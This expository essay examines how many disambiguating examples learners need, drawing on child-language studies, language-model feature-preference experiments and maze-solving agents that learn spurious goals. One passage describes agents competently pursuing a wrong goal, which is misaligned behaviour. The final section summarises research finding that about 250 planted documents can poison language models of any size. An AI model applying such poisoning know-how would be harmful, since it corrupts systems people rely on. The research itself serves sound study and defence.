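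Quality filters change the rate of disambiguating examples whenever they are more likely to keep some kinds of sentence than others. The new rate is the old rate multiplied by the share of these examples that the filter keeps, divided by the share of all sentences that it keeps. For example, a filter that favours text resembling an encyclopaedia might keep a tenth of all sentences but only a twentieth of the disambiguating questions, because it discards most forums and interviews. The rate per sentence would then halve. If the filter discarded simple questions even more readily, the rate per *question* would rise at the same time.

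The date of collection also matters. Milošević and Perovic dated the four changes they found in machine-learning abstracts to October 2016, February 2018, November 2020 and December 2022. The changes were between 16 months and almost three years apart, so an open corpus collected a few years before a closed one may be a poor substitute for it in anything that depends on subject matter.

### Text written by machines

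Yang and colleagues' 100-million-word corpus includes 22 million words from TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by a language model. The share is much smaller in their other corpora, at 4 million words out of 50 million in the next largest. If the stories contained no disambiguating questions, the rate of such questions in the other 78 million words would be more than a quarter higher than in the whole corpus.

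Stories generated by one model share its tendencies and the instructions it received, so a million of them can provide less evidence about English than a few thousand stories by different people. Resampling them as separate documents would give a confidence interval that is much too narrow for conclusions about stories in general.

Machine-written sentences can be good evidence for a rule of grammar. A model that has mastered English questions will nearly always move the right auxiliary to the front, and it probably makes fewer mistakes than people do when they talk. Assuming that machine-written text favours the intended rule is riskier when the rule is about honesty. If the model that wrote the text tends to flatter people, its answers are evidence for the spurious rule, and a corpus with many of them will contain more such evidence than the same amount of human writing.

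### Things that go unwritten, and pages about the test itself

People don't write down what they expect readers to know. Instructions for a frozen pizza say how hot the oven should be, but may not say to remove the plastic film. A household robot that learned from such instructions could adopt the rule "put the food in the oven as it is", which fits all of them. Everyone who cooks a pizza removes the film first, which is evidence against that rule, but little of this evidence reaches the web. Even an accurate count of the text would therefore greatly underestimate how often people remove the film.

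This is not a problem for grammar, because the evidence consists of the sentences themselves. But sentences that are on the web only because linguists put them there do cause a problem. A lecture handout might show "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" above "Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?", with an asterisk before the second to mark it as ungrammatical.

How useful the handout is depends on the learner. A simple model that predicts words and ignores asterisks gets one example of each rule, and the two cancel out. A model that has learned what the asterisk means gets the correction that, according to Lasnik and Uriagereka, children do not receive. It can then reject even "front any auxiliary", which no ordinary question refutes. The handout may also state the rule outright. That statement isn't an example under the earlier definition, but a capable model might learn more from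 it than from hundreds of questions.

It therefore makes sense to count such pages separately and report the rate with and without them. They would probably make little difference for the question rule, since even 10,000 handouts with 20 disambiguating questions each would add only 200,000 examples to the 6 million in the imaginary corpus. For rarer constructions that appear mostly in linguists' articles, these pages could supply most of the examples. Developers also have reason to identify them because a model trained on the sentences that researchers later use to test it, along with the correct judgements, can pass the test from memory.

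### From newspapers to conversation

Pullum and Scholz used newspapers as a guide to what children hear, assuming that constructions occur at roughly the same rates in different kinds of English. They reasoned that how often a construction occurs depends mainly on what people need to say, and that this varies little between genres. As support, they cited the linguist Richard Hudson's finding that about 37 per cent of the words in running text are nouns, whether the text is formal or informal, spoken or written. But the stable frequency of such a common word class is weak evidence that constructions occurring once in several thousand sentences are also stable.

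They also presented evidence against their own argument. The linguist Douglas Biber had counted reduced relative clauses, such as "proposed by the committee" in "the changes proposed by the committee". He found about 31 per 10,000 words in journalism but only one in face-to-face conversation. The mixture of genres can therefore matter more than the size of the sample. A corpus with nine parts journalism to one part conversation would have 28 of these clauses per 10,000 words, while one with the proportions reversed would have 4. Biber's figures don't apply directly to the question rule, though, because reduced clauses have no auxiliary. A question like "Are the changes proposed by the committee popular?" therefore doesn't distinguish between the candidate rules.

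Pullum and Scholz replied that other constructions are rarer in print than in speech, so the genre argument "cuts both ways". They found only two cases of "n't not", as in "We can't not go", in a varied collection of texts with more than 222,000 words ending in "n't", and both were quotations from speech. Sentences like "Under the sink needs some attention" are also nearly impossible to find in print. A linguist who searched only newspapers might conclude that children had no chance to learn these constructions. Pullum and Scholz added that defenders of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument had to show that rates differ enough between genres to matter.

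Their reply shows that print can mislead in either direction, which is a reason not to use it to estimate speech. Anyone who applies a newspaper's rate to children is also making a claim that needs evidence. For disambiguating questions, counts that others made in 2002 settled the matter. These questions made up 1 per cent of the newspaper's questions, about 15 times the rate in speech to Nina.

Pullum and Scholz also made the more careful prediction that nobody would find a construction that children learn early and that adults use freely except around young children. Sampson's failure to find yes-or-no questions with a relative clause on the subject is consistent with this prediction, because these questions were missing from adult conversation too. The prediction can therefore be true even if newspapers are a bad guide to both adult conversation and speech to children.

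Ordinary conversation may not be a good substitute for speech to children either. Pullum and Scholz cite a study by the linguist Sandra Thompson in which only one of more than 300 adjectives in spontaneous talk came before the noun in a phrase like "the red duck". Nina's caretakers seem to have used such phrases constantly, since they had to tell her which toy they meant.

### What Wikipedia teaches about "wanna"

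Yang and colleagues tested the effect of genre by training networks on Wikipedia and on their child-style mixture of speech and simple writing, with the same number of words in each. They then showed the networks pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured how often the networks gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives the average scores of three transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, for each amount of text.

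| Words of training text | Questions: Wikipedia | Questions: child-style mixture | "Wanna": Wikipedia | "Wanna": child-style mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 61.0% | 55.0% | 25.6% | 64.9% |
| 30 million | 59.2% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 61.5% |
| 50 million | 58.7% | 54.1% | 51.4% | 75.2% |
| 100 million | 60.4% | 51.9% | 65.7% | 92.1% |

Yang and colleagues write that the child-style text was better for learning question formation, but their scores show the reverse for every amount of text. We would expect this if relative clauses on subjects are more common in writing than in speech. But none of the scores is high, and the difference could have other causes.

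The Wikipedia-trained networks did much worse on "wanna". English speakers can shorten "Who do you want to kiss?" to "Who do you wanna kiss?", but they can't shorten "Who do you want to laugh?", which asks who should do the laughing. The spurious rule is that "want to" can always become "wanna". Every correct use of "wanna" fits that rule, so Freidin's problem arises again, and Yang and colleagues put the direct evidence at zero.

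The networks therefore had to learn from ordinary uses of the word, which are rare in Wikipedia. Only 0.011 per cent of the sentences in the 100-million-word Wikipedia corpus contain "wanna". That is about 550 sentences if the average length is 20 words, and many of these uses are probably in song titles. Yang and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned too little about the word to pick up its grammar, and relied instead on which question words tend to go with which verbs. Test pairs such as "When do you wanna laugh?" and "Who do you wanna laugh?" differ only in the question word, so a network relying on those pairings could easily choose the wrong sentence. Scores also varied widely among the three networks trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia, so their average of 65.7 per cent is not reliable evidence that they were learning the rule.

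The same weakness in the test makes the high scores harder to interpret. A program that only counts sequences of up to five words scored 74 per cent after 100 million words of the child-style mixture, but 6 per cent after 50 million. Some of the transformers' success may also come from familiar word combinations. Still, a larger amount of mostly written text was no substitute for speech. GPT-2, an older language model with the same design as the larger transformers, was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, mostly from the web, but chose the grammatical "wanna" sentence only 43.6 per cent of the time.

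## How many examples would be enough

Whether a child who hears about 750 disambiguating questions by the age of three has heard a lot depends on how many the child needs. *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears* (Pearl, 2021) frames the dispute this way, calling the stimulus poor if children need more data than they seem to get. Counting sentences in transcripts shows only how much data they get.

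"Enough" can mean enough for an ideal reasoner, who draws every justified conclusion from every sentence, or enough for a particular learner, such as a three-year-old or a neural network, to adopt the rule in practice. A real learner may need far more examples than an ideal one.

Neither meaning requires certainty. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that no procedure can learn any interesting class of grammars from correct sentences alone, if success means settling on exactly the right grammar and never revising it. Scholz and Pullum (2006), in *Irrational Nativist Exuberance*, point out that the same problem arises for simple facts about words. Any finite list of words ending in "-ish" fits both the rule that the suffix attaches to all nouns and the rule that it attaches to all nouns except "arachnophobe". Children do learn to use "-ish" from examples, so Gold's standard is too strict.

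### Four examples for an ideal reasoner

Suppose a reasoner is choosing between the main-clause rule and the first-auxiliary rule, and starts out thinking the first-auxiliary rule a million times more probable. Suppose also that in 1 per cent of the questions on which the rules disagree, speakers slip and produce the form that the other rule predicts. A question that fronts the main-clause auxiliary then has a probability of 99 per cent if the main-clause rule is right and 1 per cent if the first-auxiliary rule is right. By Bayes' theorem, each such question multiplies the odds in favour of the main-clause rule by 99, so after *k* of them the odds are

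99^*k* / 1,000,000.

After three questions, the odds in favour of the main-clause rule are 0.97 to 1. After the fourth, they are 96 to 1.

If speakers slip 10 per cent of the time, each correct question multiplies the odds by only 9, and each slip divides them by 9. The reasoner therefore needs seven more correct questions than slips, which brings the odds to 4.8 to 1. Hearing that many takes about nine questions on average. In general, if the odds against the intended rule start at *K* to 1 and the share of slips is *q*, the surplus of correct examples has to exceed

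ln *K* / ln((1 − *q*)/*q*).

Even an extreme prejudice takes few examples to overcome, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds. Starting at a trillion to one instead of a million to one raises it from four to seven. Severe noise has a larger effect. With 40 per cent slips, the reasoner needs a surplus of 35, which takes about 175 questions.

The rule "front any auxiliary" is harder to eliminate. It loses ground only because it spreads its probability over more forms, an effect that, as Pearl notes, researchers call the size principle. Overcoming a million to one takes 20 correct questions if speakers who could front either auxiliary would choose each half the time, and 132 if they would choose the wrong one only one time in ten. (Both figures ignore slips.)

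Even the strictest count from Nina's transcripts implies about 160 examples by the age of three. If a child could expect only a tenth as many, 16, the chance of hearing fewer than four would be about 1 in 11,000, assuming the examples came independently. An ideal reasoner choosing between the two original rules would therefore have ample evidence. But unlike a child, it would already have both rules in mind, parse every question correctly and remember all the questions.

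### When a longer rule pays for itself

The starting odds of a million to one were arbitrary. Hsu and Chater (2010), in *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, calculate them from the complexity of the rules. They imagine a learner that looks for the shortest way to write down both its grammar and everything it has heard. A more complicated grammar takes more bits to write down, but if it predicts speech more accurately, the speech takes fewer. (Recording something that had a probability of *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a certainty takes none.) The learner should adopt the longer grammar when

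number of uses × bits saved per use > extra bits in the grammar.

This is the Bayesian calculation on a logarithmic scale. Each extra bit in a grammar halves its starting probability, so odds of a million to one against correspond to about 20 bits. A disambiguating question with 1 per cent noise provides log₂ 99, or 6.6, bits of evidence. Three such questions bring the odds almost to even, and a fourth decides between the grammars. If the two grammars are equally long, they start with equal odds and one example is enough. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013) apply the same preference for simplicity to the wider problem of how children learn language without correction in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*.

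Hsu and Chater worked through 19 restrictions in English. For instance, people say "I gave the museum some money" but not "I donated the museum some money". A learner who assumed that "donate" works like "give" would expect the form "donated some money to the museum" only 20 per cent of the time, and would need 2.3 bits to record it each time. A learner who knew the restriction would need no bits for this, and would save more by predicting "give" more accurately.

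The table shows five of their results, which are based on frequencies from a corpus of 385 million words of American English. The ranges reflect different assumptions about the size of the rest of the learner's grammar, and the last column assumes that a child hears 6 million words a year.

| What speakers don't say | Extra bits in the grammar | Bits saved per use | Uses heard per year | Uses needed | Years needed |
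|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I donated the library a book" | 45–90 | 3.4 | 15 | 13–26 | 0.9–1.7 |
| "I came the train" | 45–90 | 0.1 | 534 | 416–831 | 0.8–1.6 |
| "Jimmy is shorter than she's" | 112–202 | 1.1 | 1,723 | 103–185 | about 0.1 |
| "Who do you think that called mom?" | 248–417 | 0.1 | 24 | 1,703–2,866 | 70–118 |
| "Which team do you wanna win?" | 158–283 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 5,694–10,185 | 21,000–38,000 |

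The number of uses needed depends more on the saving than on the length of the rule. In the fourth row, where "that" is optional, speakers leave it out about 95 per cent of the time, so a learner will hardly notice that they always leave it out after "who do you think" when "who" is the subject of the next verb. Adults know the last two restrictions, so they must either learn them as part of a more general rule or use information that the calculation omits, such as intonation or context.

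The estimates also depend on the choice of corpus. An ideal learner would need four to seven months to learn when "going to" can't become "gonna" if its input resembled speech to children, but 33 to 59 years if it resembled the spoken part of the American corpus, where "gonna" is much rarer.

These are minimum amounts for an ideal learner, and Hsu and Chater do not expect them to predict the age at which a child learns each rule. But the amounts are somewhat related to what children know. The psychologist Anna Theakston had asked eight-year-olds whether sentences that misused verbs were acceptable. For the eight verbs that both studies covered, the children were generally more tolerant of mistakes with verbs whose restrictions were harder to learn by Hsu and Chater's measure. The measure fitted the children's answers better than verb frequency did, although "pour" was an exception.

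The question rule is not among the 19 cases, but the same method can be used to estimate how much evidence it might need. Suppose the main-clause rule took 417 more bits to encode than the first-auxiliary rule, as many as the longest restriction in the table. At a saving of 6.6 bits per question, about 63 disambiguating questions would make up the difference. A child who heard five a week would reach that number in about three months.

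### Dropped subjects as a yardstick

Legate and Yang wanted to know what real children need. Since nobody could give an absolute number, they looked for another piece of grammar that children learn at about the same age, and asked how much evidence there is for that. Their argument has five premises:

1. If children settle two either-or choices about grammar at the same age, the evidence for each should be about equally frequent.
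2. English-speaking children stop leaving out the subjects of sentences at around 36 months.
3. What teaches them is sentences like "There's a dog outside", which make up 1.2 per cent of what adults say to them (140 of 11,214 sentences).
4. Children know the question rule by three years and two months, the age of the youngest child in Crain and Nakayama's experiment.
5. Disambiguating questions are about 40 times rarer than "there" sentences.

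They conclude that children do not learn the question rule from disambiguating questions.

The third premise relies on a theory that Nina Hyams published in 1986. In "There's a dog outside", the word "there" only fills the subject position and doesn't refer to a place. Linguists call such a word an expletive. A language that lets speakers leave subjects out, such as Italian, doesn't need expletives, so hearing one suggests that subjects are obligatory.

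Legate and Yang give a second comparison. In German and Dutch main clauses, the verb comes second even if the object comes first, as in the German "Den Ball wirft Anna" (literally "the ball throws Anna", meaning that Anna throws it). Children master this pattern at about three, and object-verb-subject sentences like this one again make up about 1.2 per cent of their input.

Small samples can't explain the gap. Even after allowing for clustering, the lowest plausible rate for "there" sentences is more than 15 times the highest plausible rate for Nina's questions. In 2.5 million utterances, a child would hear about 30,000 "there" sentences and 750 disambiguating questions. If the question rule also took 30,000 examples, a child with Nina's input would need 120 years to learn it.

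### Does the same age mean the same amount of evidence?

Legate and Yang's first premise, which they say must hold in any adequate model of learning, does not hold for the learner that Hsu and Chater describe. In the table, the restrictions on "donate" and "come" add the same number of bits to the grammar, and an ideal learner would acquire them in almost the same time, even though the child hears "come" about 36 times as often. The learning times are so close because each use of "donate" is far more surprising to a learner who doesn't yet know the restriction. Two either-or choices can therefore differ in frequency by almost as much as the two in the yardstick and still take equally long to learn.

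An anonymous reviewer had worried that 1.2 per cent might be more than children need. Legate and Yang replied that children would then have learned sooner, as they do in French, where finite verbs come before "pas" (not). Sentences that show this make up 7 per cent of the input, and children get the order right by 18 months. More evidence goes with earlier learning in this comparison, but the numbers fit only loosely. If French children also needed 30,000 examples and could use them from birth, they would have had enough at about six months old, before they could talk. The two cases agree only if children start using this kind of evidence at about 14 months. That is possible, but then the age at which children learn a rule would depend partly on when they are ready to learn.

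The comparison also assumes that children begin with equally strong biases in both cases. Legate and Yang give a reason to doubt this later in their paper, where they argue that innate knowledge distorts the relation between how often children hear a pattern and when they learn it. Almost every English sentence has a subject, but children take three years to stop leaving out the subject. If biases can have that effect, children can learn two patterns at the same age without having heard the same amount of evidence for each.

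They could reply that this is their conclusion: children needed so few disambiguating questions because they favoured the main-clause rule from the start. The reply is reasonable, but it does not fully support their claim that the knowledge is available without experience, since a child with a moderate bias might still need a few hundred examples. The comparison also does not show that the bias is specific to language. Dupre's *Innateness and Language*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats showing this as a separate step, which comes after showing that children bring something innate to the task.

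Critics have mostly attacked the choice of "there" sentences. In *Response to Anderson*, a letter to *Language*, Pullum (2009) says that Hyams's theory rests on at least half a dozen false or doubtful assumptions, which he and Scholz listed in their 2002 reply. The most important is that every language either requires subjects or lets speakers omit them, but colloquial Finnish and Estonian let speakers omit them only under complicated conditions. Pullum also suggests a way to test whether the frequency of "there" sentences controls learning. They are twice as common in Danish as in English, so if it does, Danish children might be expected to learn some things faster.

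Recent data on children add to the doubt. Bosch and Biberauer, in *On the formal heterogeneity of expletive subjects*, compared two kinds of expletive in the speech of children learning English, German and Dutch. Between the ages of 20 and 50 months, the children often left out the "it" in weather sentences such as "It's raining". But they nearly always produced words like "there" where the grammar required them, and the English-speaking children showed no detectable tendency to drop "there". If children who use "there" correctly still omit other subjects, hearing "there" probably doesn't teach them everything about subjects at once.

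Replacing "there" sentences with other evidence would not necessarily help Pullum and Scholz. If every English sentence with an obligatory pronoun counted, the benchmark would rise far above 1.2 per cent and the gap would widen. But it would then be hard to explain why children with so much evidence take three years to learn that subjects are obligatory, unless the delay has little to do with how often they hear the evidence. They might already know the rule and still leave subjects out because long sentences are hard to produce.

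The linguist Stephen Anderson had praised the yardstick as a precise account of how prominent evidence must be. Pullum responded that its two frequencies were "a couple of ballpark guesses". Anderson conceded in reply that Legate and Yang may not have found the exact threshold, but said that any learner must have one, because children hear many ungrammatical sentences without adopting their mistakes. He is right that noise creates a threshold, but in the Bayesian calculation it depends on how many of the *relevant* questions contain slips. If one in ten does, the threshold is only seven net examples.

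The comparison also assumes that only disambiguating questions can teach the question rule, but Scholz and Pullum cite a neural network that learned to predict the correct questions without having any in its training data. With so many doubtful premises, the comparison can't show that 750 examples are too few. Still, anyone who thinks children learn the rule from those examples has to explain why 750 should be enough for questions if the rule for subjects takes 30,000.

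### A wrong goal with a nearly perfect score

For agents, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result about how rare disambiguating examples can be before training may fail to eliminate a wrong goal. Training seldom finds the best possible policy, so they ask which policies come close enough to pass for it. Let *V*(π, Λ) be the average reward that policy π earns under the true goal in a collection of levels Λ, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy is near-optimal in training if

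*V*(π, Λ_train) ≥ max *V*(·, Λ_train) − ε,

where max *V*(·, Λ_train) is the best average that any policy can achieve and ε is the shortfall that training tolerates.

As before, α is the share of training levels that are *C*-distinguishing and β is the share in use. The remaining levels are non-distinguishing. Their Theorem 1 says that if

α ≤ ε,

then at least one near-optimal policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use, while falling short of the best possible true reward there by more than β*C*.

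The proof is short. Consider a simulated mouse that always heads for the corner. In the non-distinguishing mazes, it loses nothing. In the others it can lose at most 1, the whole reward, and these make up a share α of the total. Its average loss in training is therefore at most

(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α,

which is within the tolerance ε. For example, if one training maze in 200 is distinguishing, the mouse loses at most 0.005 on average. If ε is 0.01, it counts as near-optimal. In use, if every maze is distinguishing and *C* is 0.5, some corner-seeking mouse with this training score will lose more than half of the maximum reward.

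The theorem proves that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. A mouse that goes for the cheese is also near-optimal, and the proof does not show which of the two will result from training. That depends on the learner's inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of the model. A learner that strongly favours cheese could acquire the right goal even when α is zero.

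Training can still be unsafe when α is greater than ε, because the theorem's proof assumes the worst case, in which the mouse loses all the reward in each distinguishing maze. If it lost only a fifth of the reward in those mazes, its average loss would be α/5, and it could pass as near-optimal with α as high as 5ε. Only perfect training (ε = 0) would force the mouse to do as well as possible in every maze that occurs, however rare.

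### Number and share

The Bayesian and description-length calculations depend on the number of disambiguating examples. Each ambiguous sentence is equally probable under both rules, so adding more of them doesn't change the odds. Theorem 1 depends only on α, the share of examples that are disambiguating. Doubling the training data without changing the mixture doubles the number of disambiguating mazes but leaves α the same, while adding ambiguous mazes lowers α.

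The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. The 750 questions a child might hear by the age of three are nearly 200 times as many as the ideal reasoner needs, but only 0.03 per cent of the child's input. A learner that tolerated an average loss of 0.1 per cent per sentence, and lost at most 1 on any sentence, could get all 750 wrong and still count as near-optimal.

Legate and Yang compare shares, but both shares apply to the same three years of listening, so counts would give the same ratio. The learning model they favour does depend on share, because grammars compete in it and a grammar's fitness is the percentage of sentences it can analyse. If the first-auxiliary rule failed only on sentences like Nina's fourteen, its fitness on this one point would be 99.97 per cent.

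A designer can sometimes raise the share of examples that separate the intended goal from a spurious one without finding new kinds of example. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also analyse training in which an adversary chooses the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If a mouse ignored the cheese, the adversary would mostly choose mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They prove that if a policy's worst-case shortfall is within ε of the smallest achievable, its true reward after deployment will be at most ε below the best possible, whatever the original share was. This guarantee requires an adversary that can find or create such mazes, and a reward that is correct in them.

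Someone with only four disambiguating sentences could instead repeat them until they made up, say, 5 per cent of the training data. The ideal reasoner would learn nothing from the copies, since it would already have drawn every conclusion from the originals. Repetition would increase a network's training loss from getting the sentences wrong, but the network could avoid that loss by memorising them without learning the intended generalisation.

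## Experiments that vary the share of disambiguating examples

Researchers can vary the number of disambiguating examples in a neural network's training data and then test which rule the network has learned. This lets them look for a sufficiency threshold, the number or share of disambiguating examples at which a given learner adopts the intended rule. The thresholds they have found range from ten sentences or fewer to more than a hundred thousand mazes.

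### Twenty ways to sort sentences

In 2020, Warstadt and colleagues built 20 tasks in which a language model sorts sentences into two groups. Each task pairs a grammatical feature with a superficial one, and in the ambiguous examples either feature is enough to sort the sentence correctly. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a competition that later used some of these tasks, illustrates one by putting "The big dog barked" in the first group and "A dog barked" in the second. A model could sort these by the adjective or by the word "the", but the adjective is the intended feature. "A big dog barked", labelled as belonging to the first group, is therefore a disambiguating example.

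The four grammatical features included whether the main verb ends in "-ing" and whether the sentence has an irregular past tense. The five superficial features included the length of the sentence and whether it is capitalised like a title. Each training set had 10,000 sentences, of which 0, 10, 30 or 100 (0, 0.1, 0.3 or 1 per cent) were disambiguating.

Warstadt and colleagues then tested the models on disambiguating sentences built from different templates, so a model could not succeed by recognising a sentence pattern from training. They scored each model from −1 (always sorts by the superficial feature) to 1 (always sorts by the grammatical feature).

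Warstadt and colleagues used 13 versions of RoBERTa, a language model trained to predict hidden words in text. They pretrained twelve of them on Wikipedia articles and books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the public version, pretrained on about 30 billion words.

The more text a model was pretrained on, the fewer disambiguating examples it needed. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical feature when the share of disambiguating examples rose from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched between 0.3 and 1 per cent, and those pretrained on 1 million words had not fully switched even at 1 per cent. The public version sometimes used the grammatical feature with no disambiguating examples, but it still often used the superficial one.

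These thresholds combine all 20 tasks, but the threshold varied widely between tasks. When the superficial feature was sentence length, most of the models relied on the grammatical feature without any disambiguating examples. Title-style capitals were much harder to overcome. When the grammatical feature was an irregular past tense, the models trained on 1 billion words needed 100 disambiguating examples before they reliably relied on the tense rather than the capitals, while the public version needed ten. The same model can therefore have a threshold of zero for one spurious alternative and 1 per cent for another.

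### Recognising a feature without relying on it

A model might rely on "the" rather than the adjective because it cannot recognise adjectives. To check, Warstadt and colleagues also trained every model on tasks with only one useful feature. Most models did almost perfectly on these, including many with little pretraining, but models pretrained on less than 100 million words did badly on two grammatical features, the presence of an adjective and the difference between "Sue is eager to sleep" and "Sue is likely to sleep". The researchers left out a model's results for any feature it could not learn in isolation.

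In the remaining cases, a model could use the grammatical feature when only that feature fit the training data, but used the superficial one when both fit. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model learns to represent grammatical features fairly early in pretraining, but needs far more text before it favours them over superficial ones. This probably explains why so few disambiguating examples were enough. Ten or thirty sentences could hardly teach a network what an irregular past tense is, but they can change how much weight it gives to a feature it already represents.

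*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports later results from a 2023 competition in which teams trained language models on at most 100 million words. The organisers tested the models on several of these tasks with no disambiguating examples. The public RoBERTa scored 0.24, and Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, did hardly better at 0.26. Two of the competition models scored 0.47 and 0.58 despite their small corpora.

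The amount of distinct text is therefore a poor guide to a model's preferences when models differ in other ways. The model that scored 0.47 had a modified design and had gone through its 100 million words more than 450 times. The other model trained on many new examples made by recombining pieces of its text. More text still helped when the design stayed the same. According to the official results in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023), one entry scored 0.28 with 100 million words and −0.10 with 10 million.

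The competition used no disambiguating examples, so it did not measure new thresholds. Llama 2 is also far weaker than current models, which could generalise quite differently.

### How often the cheese has to move

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of disambiguating examples for simulated mice that learn by earning rewards. Each mouse lived in mazes on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, and its network started with no earlier training. There were three tasks:

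- The first is the familiar one, with the cheese usually in the top-left corner and the corner as the spurious goal.
- In the second, the cheese usually sits on a dish, which can be anywhere in the maze. The spurious goal is to reach the dish.
- In the third, the mouse earns rewards for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Most mazes have three keys and ten chests, so it makes sense to pick up every key. The rare mazes have ten keys and three chests, and a mouse that collects all the keys wastes time. The spurious goal is to collect keys for their own sake.

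The researchers varied the share from 0.001 to 10 per cent for distinguishing mazes, in which pursuing the spurious goal can reduce the mouse's reward. They also trained some mice without any distinguishing mazes and others only on them. They then measured how much reward each mouse earned in new distinguishing mazes.

Ordinary training draws mazes at random from a fixed mixture. With this method, the mice learned the intended goal only when disambiguating mazes made up about 10 per cent of the mixture in the corner and key tasks, and about 1 per cent in the dish task. Below those shares they still moved competently, but towards the wrong goal. In the corner task, for example, they went to the corner instead of the cheese.

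Training in the corner and dish tasks lasted for 200 million moves, with a new batch of 256 mazes every 32,768 moves, or about 1.6 million mazes in total. When 1 per cent of the mazes were distinguishing, the mice therefore saw about 16,000 distinguishing mazes. That was enough for the dish task, but in the corner task they needed roughly 160,000.

The difference may come from what the mouse learns from the ambiguous mazes. In the corner task, it can collect nearly all the reward in these mazes without knowing where the cheese is, so it has to learn to locate cheese from the rare disambiguating mazes alone. In the dish task, the cheese and the dish are always together in the ambiguous mazes but could be anywhere, so the mouse learns to find an object even from these mazes.

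The threshold for the dish task also depends on how the researchers presented the maze. The mouse's network receives the maze as a stack of grids, one for the walls, one for the cheese and so on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish's position on six grids and gave the cheese only one, to make the dish easier to learn about. When they used a single grid for the dish, the mice were fairly good at choosing the cheese even when distinguishing mazes were very rare. Adding copies made ordinary training much more likely to produce a mouse that went for the dish. The extra grids contained no new information, so the change came entirely from the dish's prominence in the input.

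An earlier experiment gave a lower figure. It used CoinRun, the video game in which a coin normally lies at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels was enough to make the agent pursue it. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the experiment included no smaller share except zero, so the threshold may be lower than 2 per cent.

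### Choosing the mazes where the mouse does worst

The adversary in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proof picks the mazes where the mouse's reward falls furthest short of the best possible, a shortfall known as regret. The researchers also tested programs that select training mazes this way. These programs can reduce the share of distinguishing mazes needed in the original mixture.

The simpler of their two methods keeps a list of 4,096 mazes and alternates between two steps. In one, the program draws new mazes from the original mixture, estimates the mouse's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret. In the other, it trains the mouse on mazes from the list and updates its regret estimates. If 1 per cent of the original mazes are distinguishing, a batch of 256 contains two or three. These stay on the list while the mouse ignores the cheese, and mazes it has mastered drop off. Distinguishing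 mazes therefore make up much more than 1 per cent of the training, and nobody has to identify them or know what the spurious goal is.

The more advanced method also makes altered copies of the listed mazes by adding or removing walls or moving the mouse's starting point, so one maze with the cheese away from the corner can become many.

Choosing the mazes where the mouse earns the least would not work, because walls sometimes block the cheese completely. Regret is zero in such a maze because no mouse could earn anything there, so the program discards it. When the researchers selected for low reward instead of high regret, about 80 per cent of the listed mazes in the corner task were usually impossible to solve, compared with 18 per cent of the ordinary ones. The mice did not learn to do well in either kind of maze.

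Selecting mazes by regret lowered the thresholds. In the corner task, mice trained with any version of it pursued the cheese when 1 per cent of the original mazes were distinguishing, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. The more advanced method with exact regret, which the researchers calculated by finding the best route through each maze, worked best. It did well in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to one maze in 100,000. The mice practised for the same number of moves, but training took about twice as long because the program also had to try out candidate mazes.

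Exact regret is seldom available outside such simple mazes. The alternative is to estimate the best possible reward in a maze from the highest reward the mouse has ever earned there. In the key task, distinguishing mazes had only three chests, so the mouse rarely earned a high reward by luck. The program therefore underestimated the best possible reward, and so underestimated the regret too. As a result, it failed to favour those mazes, and the more advanced method did worse than ordinary training.

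Selection also depends on finding a distinguishing maze. The simpler method can only reuse mazes drawn from the mixture, so its advantage shrinks as distinguishing mazes become rarer and disappears when there are none. The more advanced method has the same limit unless it can move the cheese. When the researchers let it do so, it produced mice with the right goal even from a mixture with no distinguishing mazes. Some mice that did well on average still had positions in which they reliably failed to fetch the cheese.

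### Number or share

These experiments leave open whether a learner needs a certain number of disambiguating examples or a certain share. Warstadt and colleagues always used 10,000 training sentences, so raising the share from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent also raised the number from ten to thirty. The distinction matters for children. Disambiguating questions made up about 0.07 per cent of the questions Nina heard, which is below the threshold for every model except the public RoBERTa. But a child might hear 750 of them by the age of three, many more than the hundred that were enough for a model trained on 10 million words.

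Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained for longer, which adds distinguishing mazes without changing their share. In the dish task, mice trained with a share of 0.1 per cent gradually stopped going for the wrong object after the usual 200 million moves. At lower shares, 1,500 million moves of ordinary training still gave worse results than most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

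The results at the lowest shares don't show that share matters more than number. At a share of 0.01 per cent, 1,500 million moves include only about 1,200 distinguishing mazes. At 0.1 per cent, 200 million moves include about 1,600, and those were not enough either.

To separate the effect of the number of special examples from the effect of their share, researchers have to keep the number fixed while changing the amount of other data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study of how an attacker could use planted documents to give a language model an unwanted behaviour. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones more ordinary text.

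The number of planted documents determined the result. At every model size, 250 were enough and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016 per cent for one with 13 billion, so a threshold stated as a share would have differed by a factor of more than 20. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where adding ordinary examples made little difference to how many planted ones it took.

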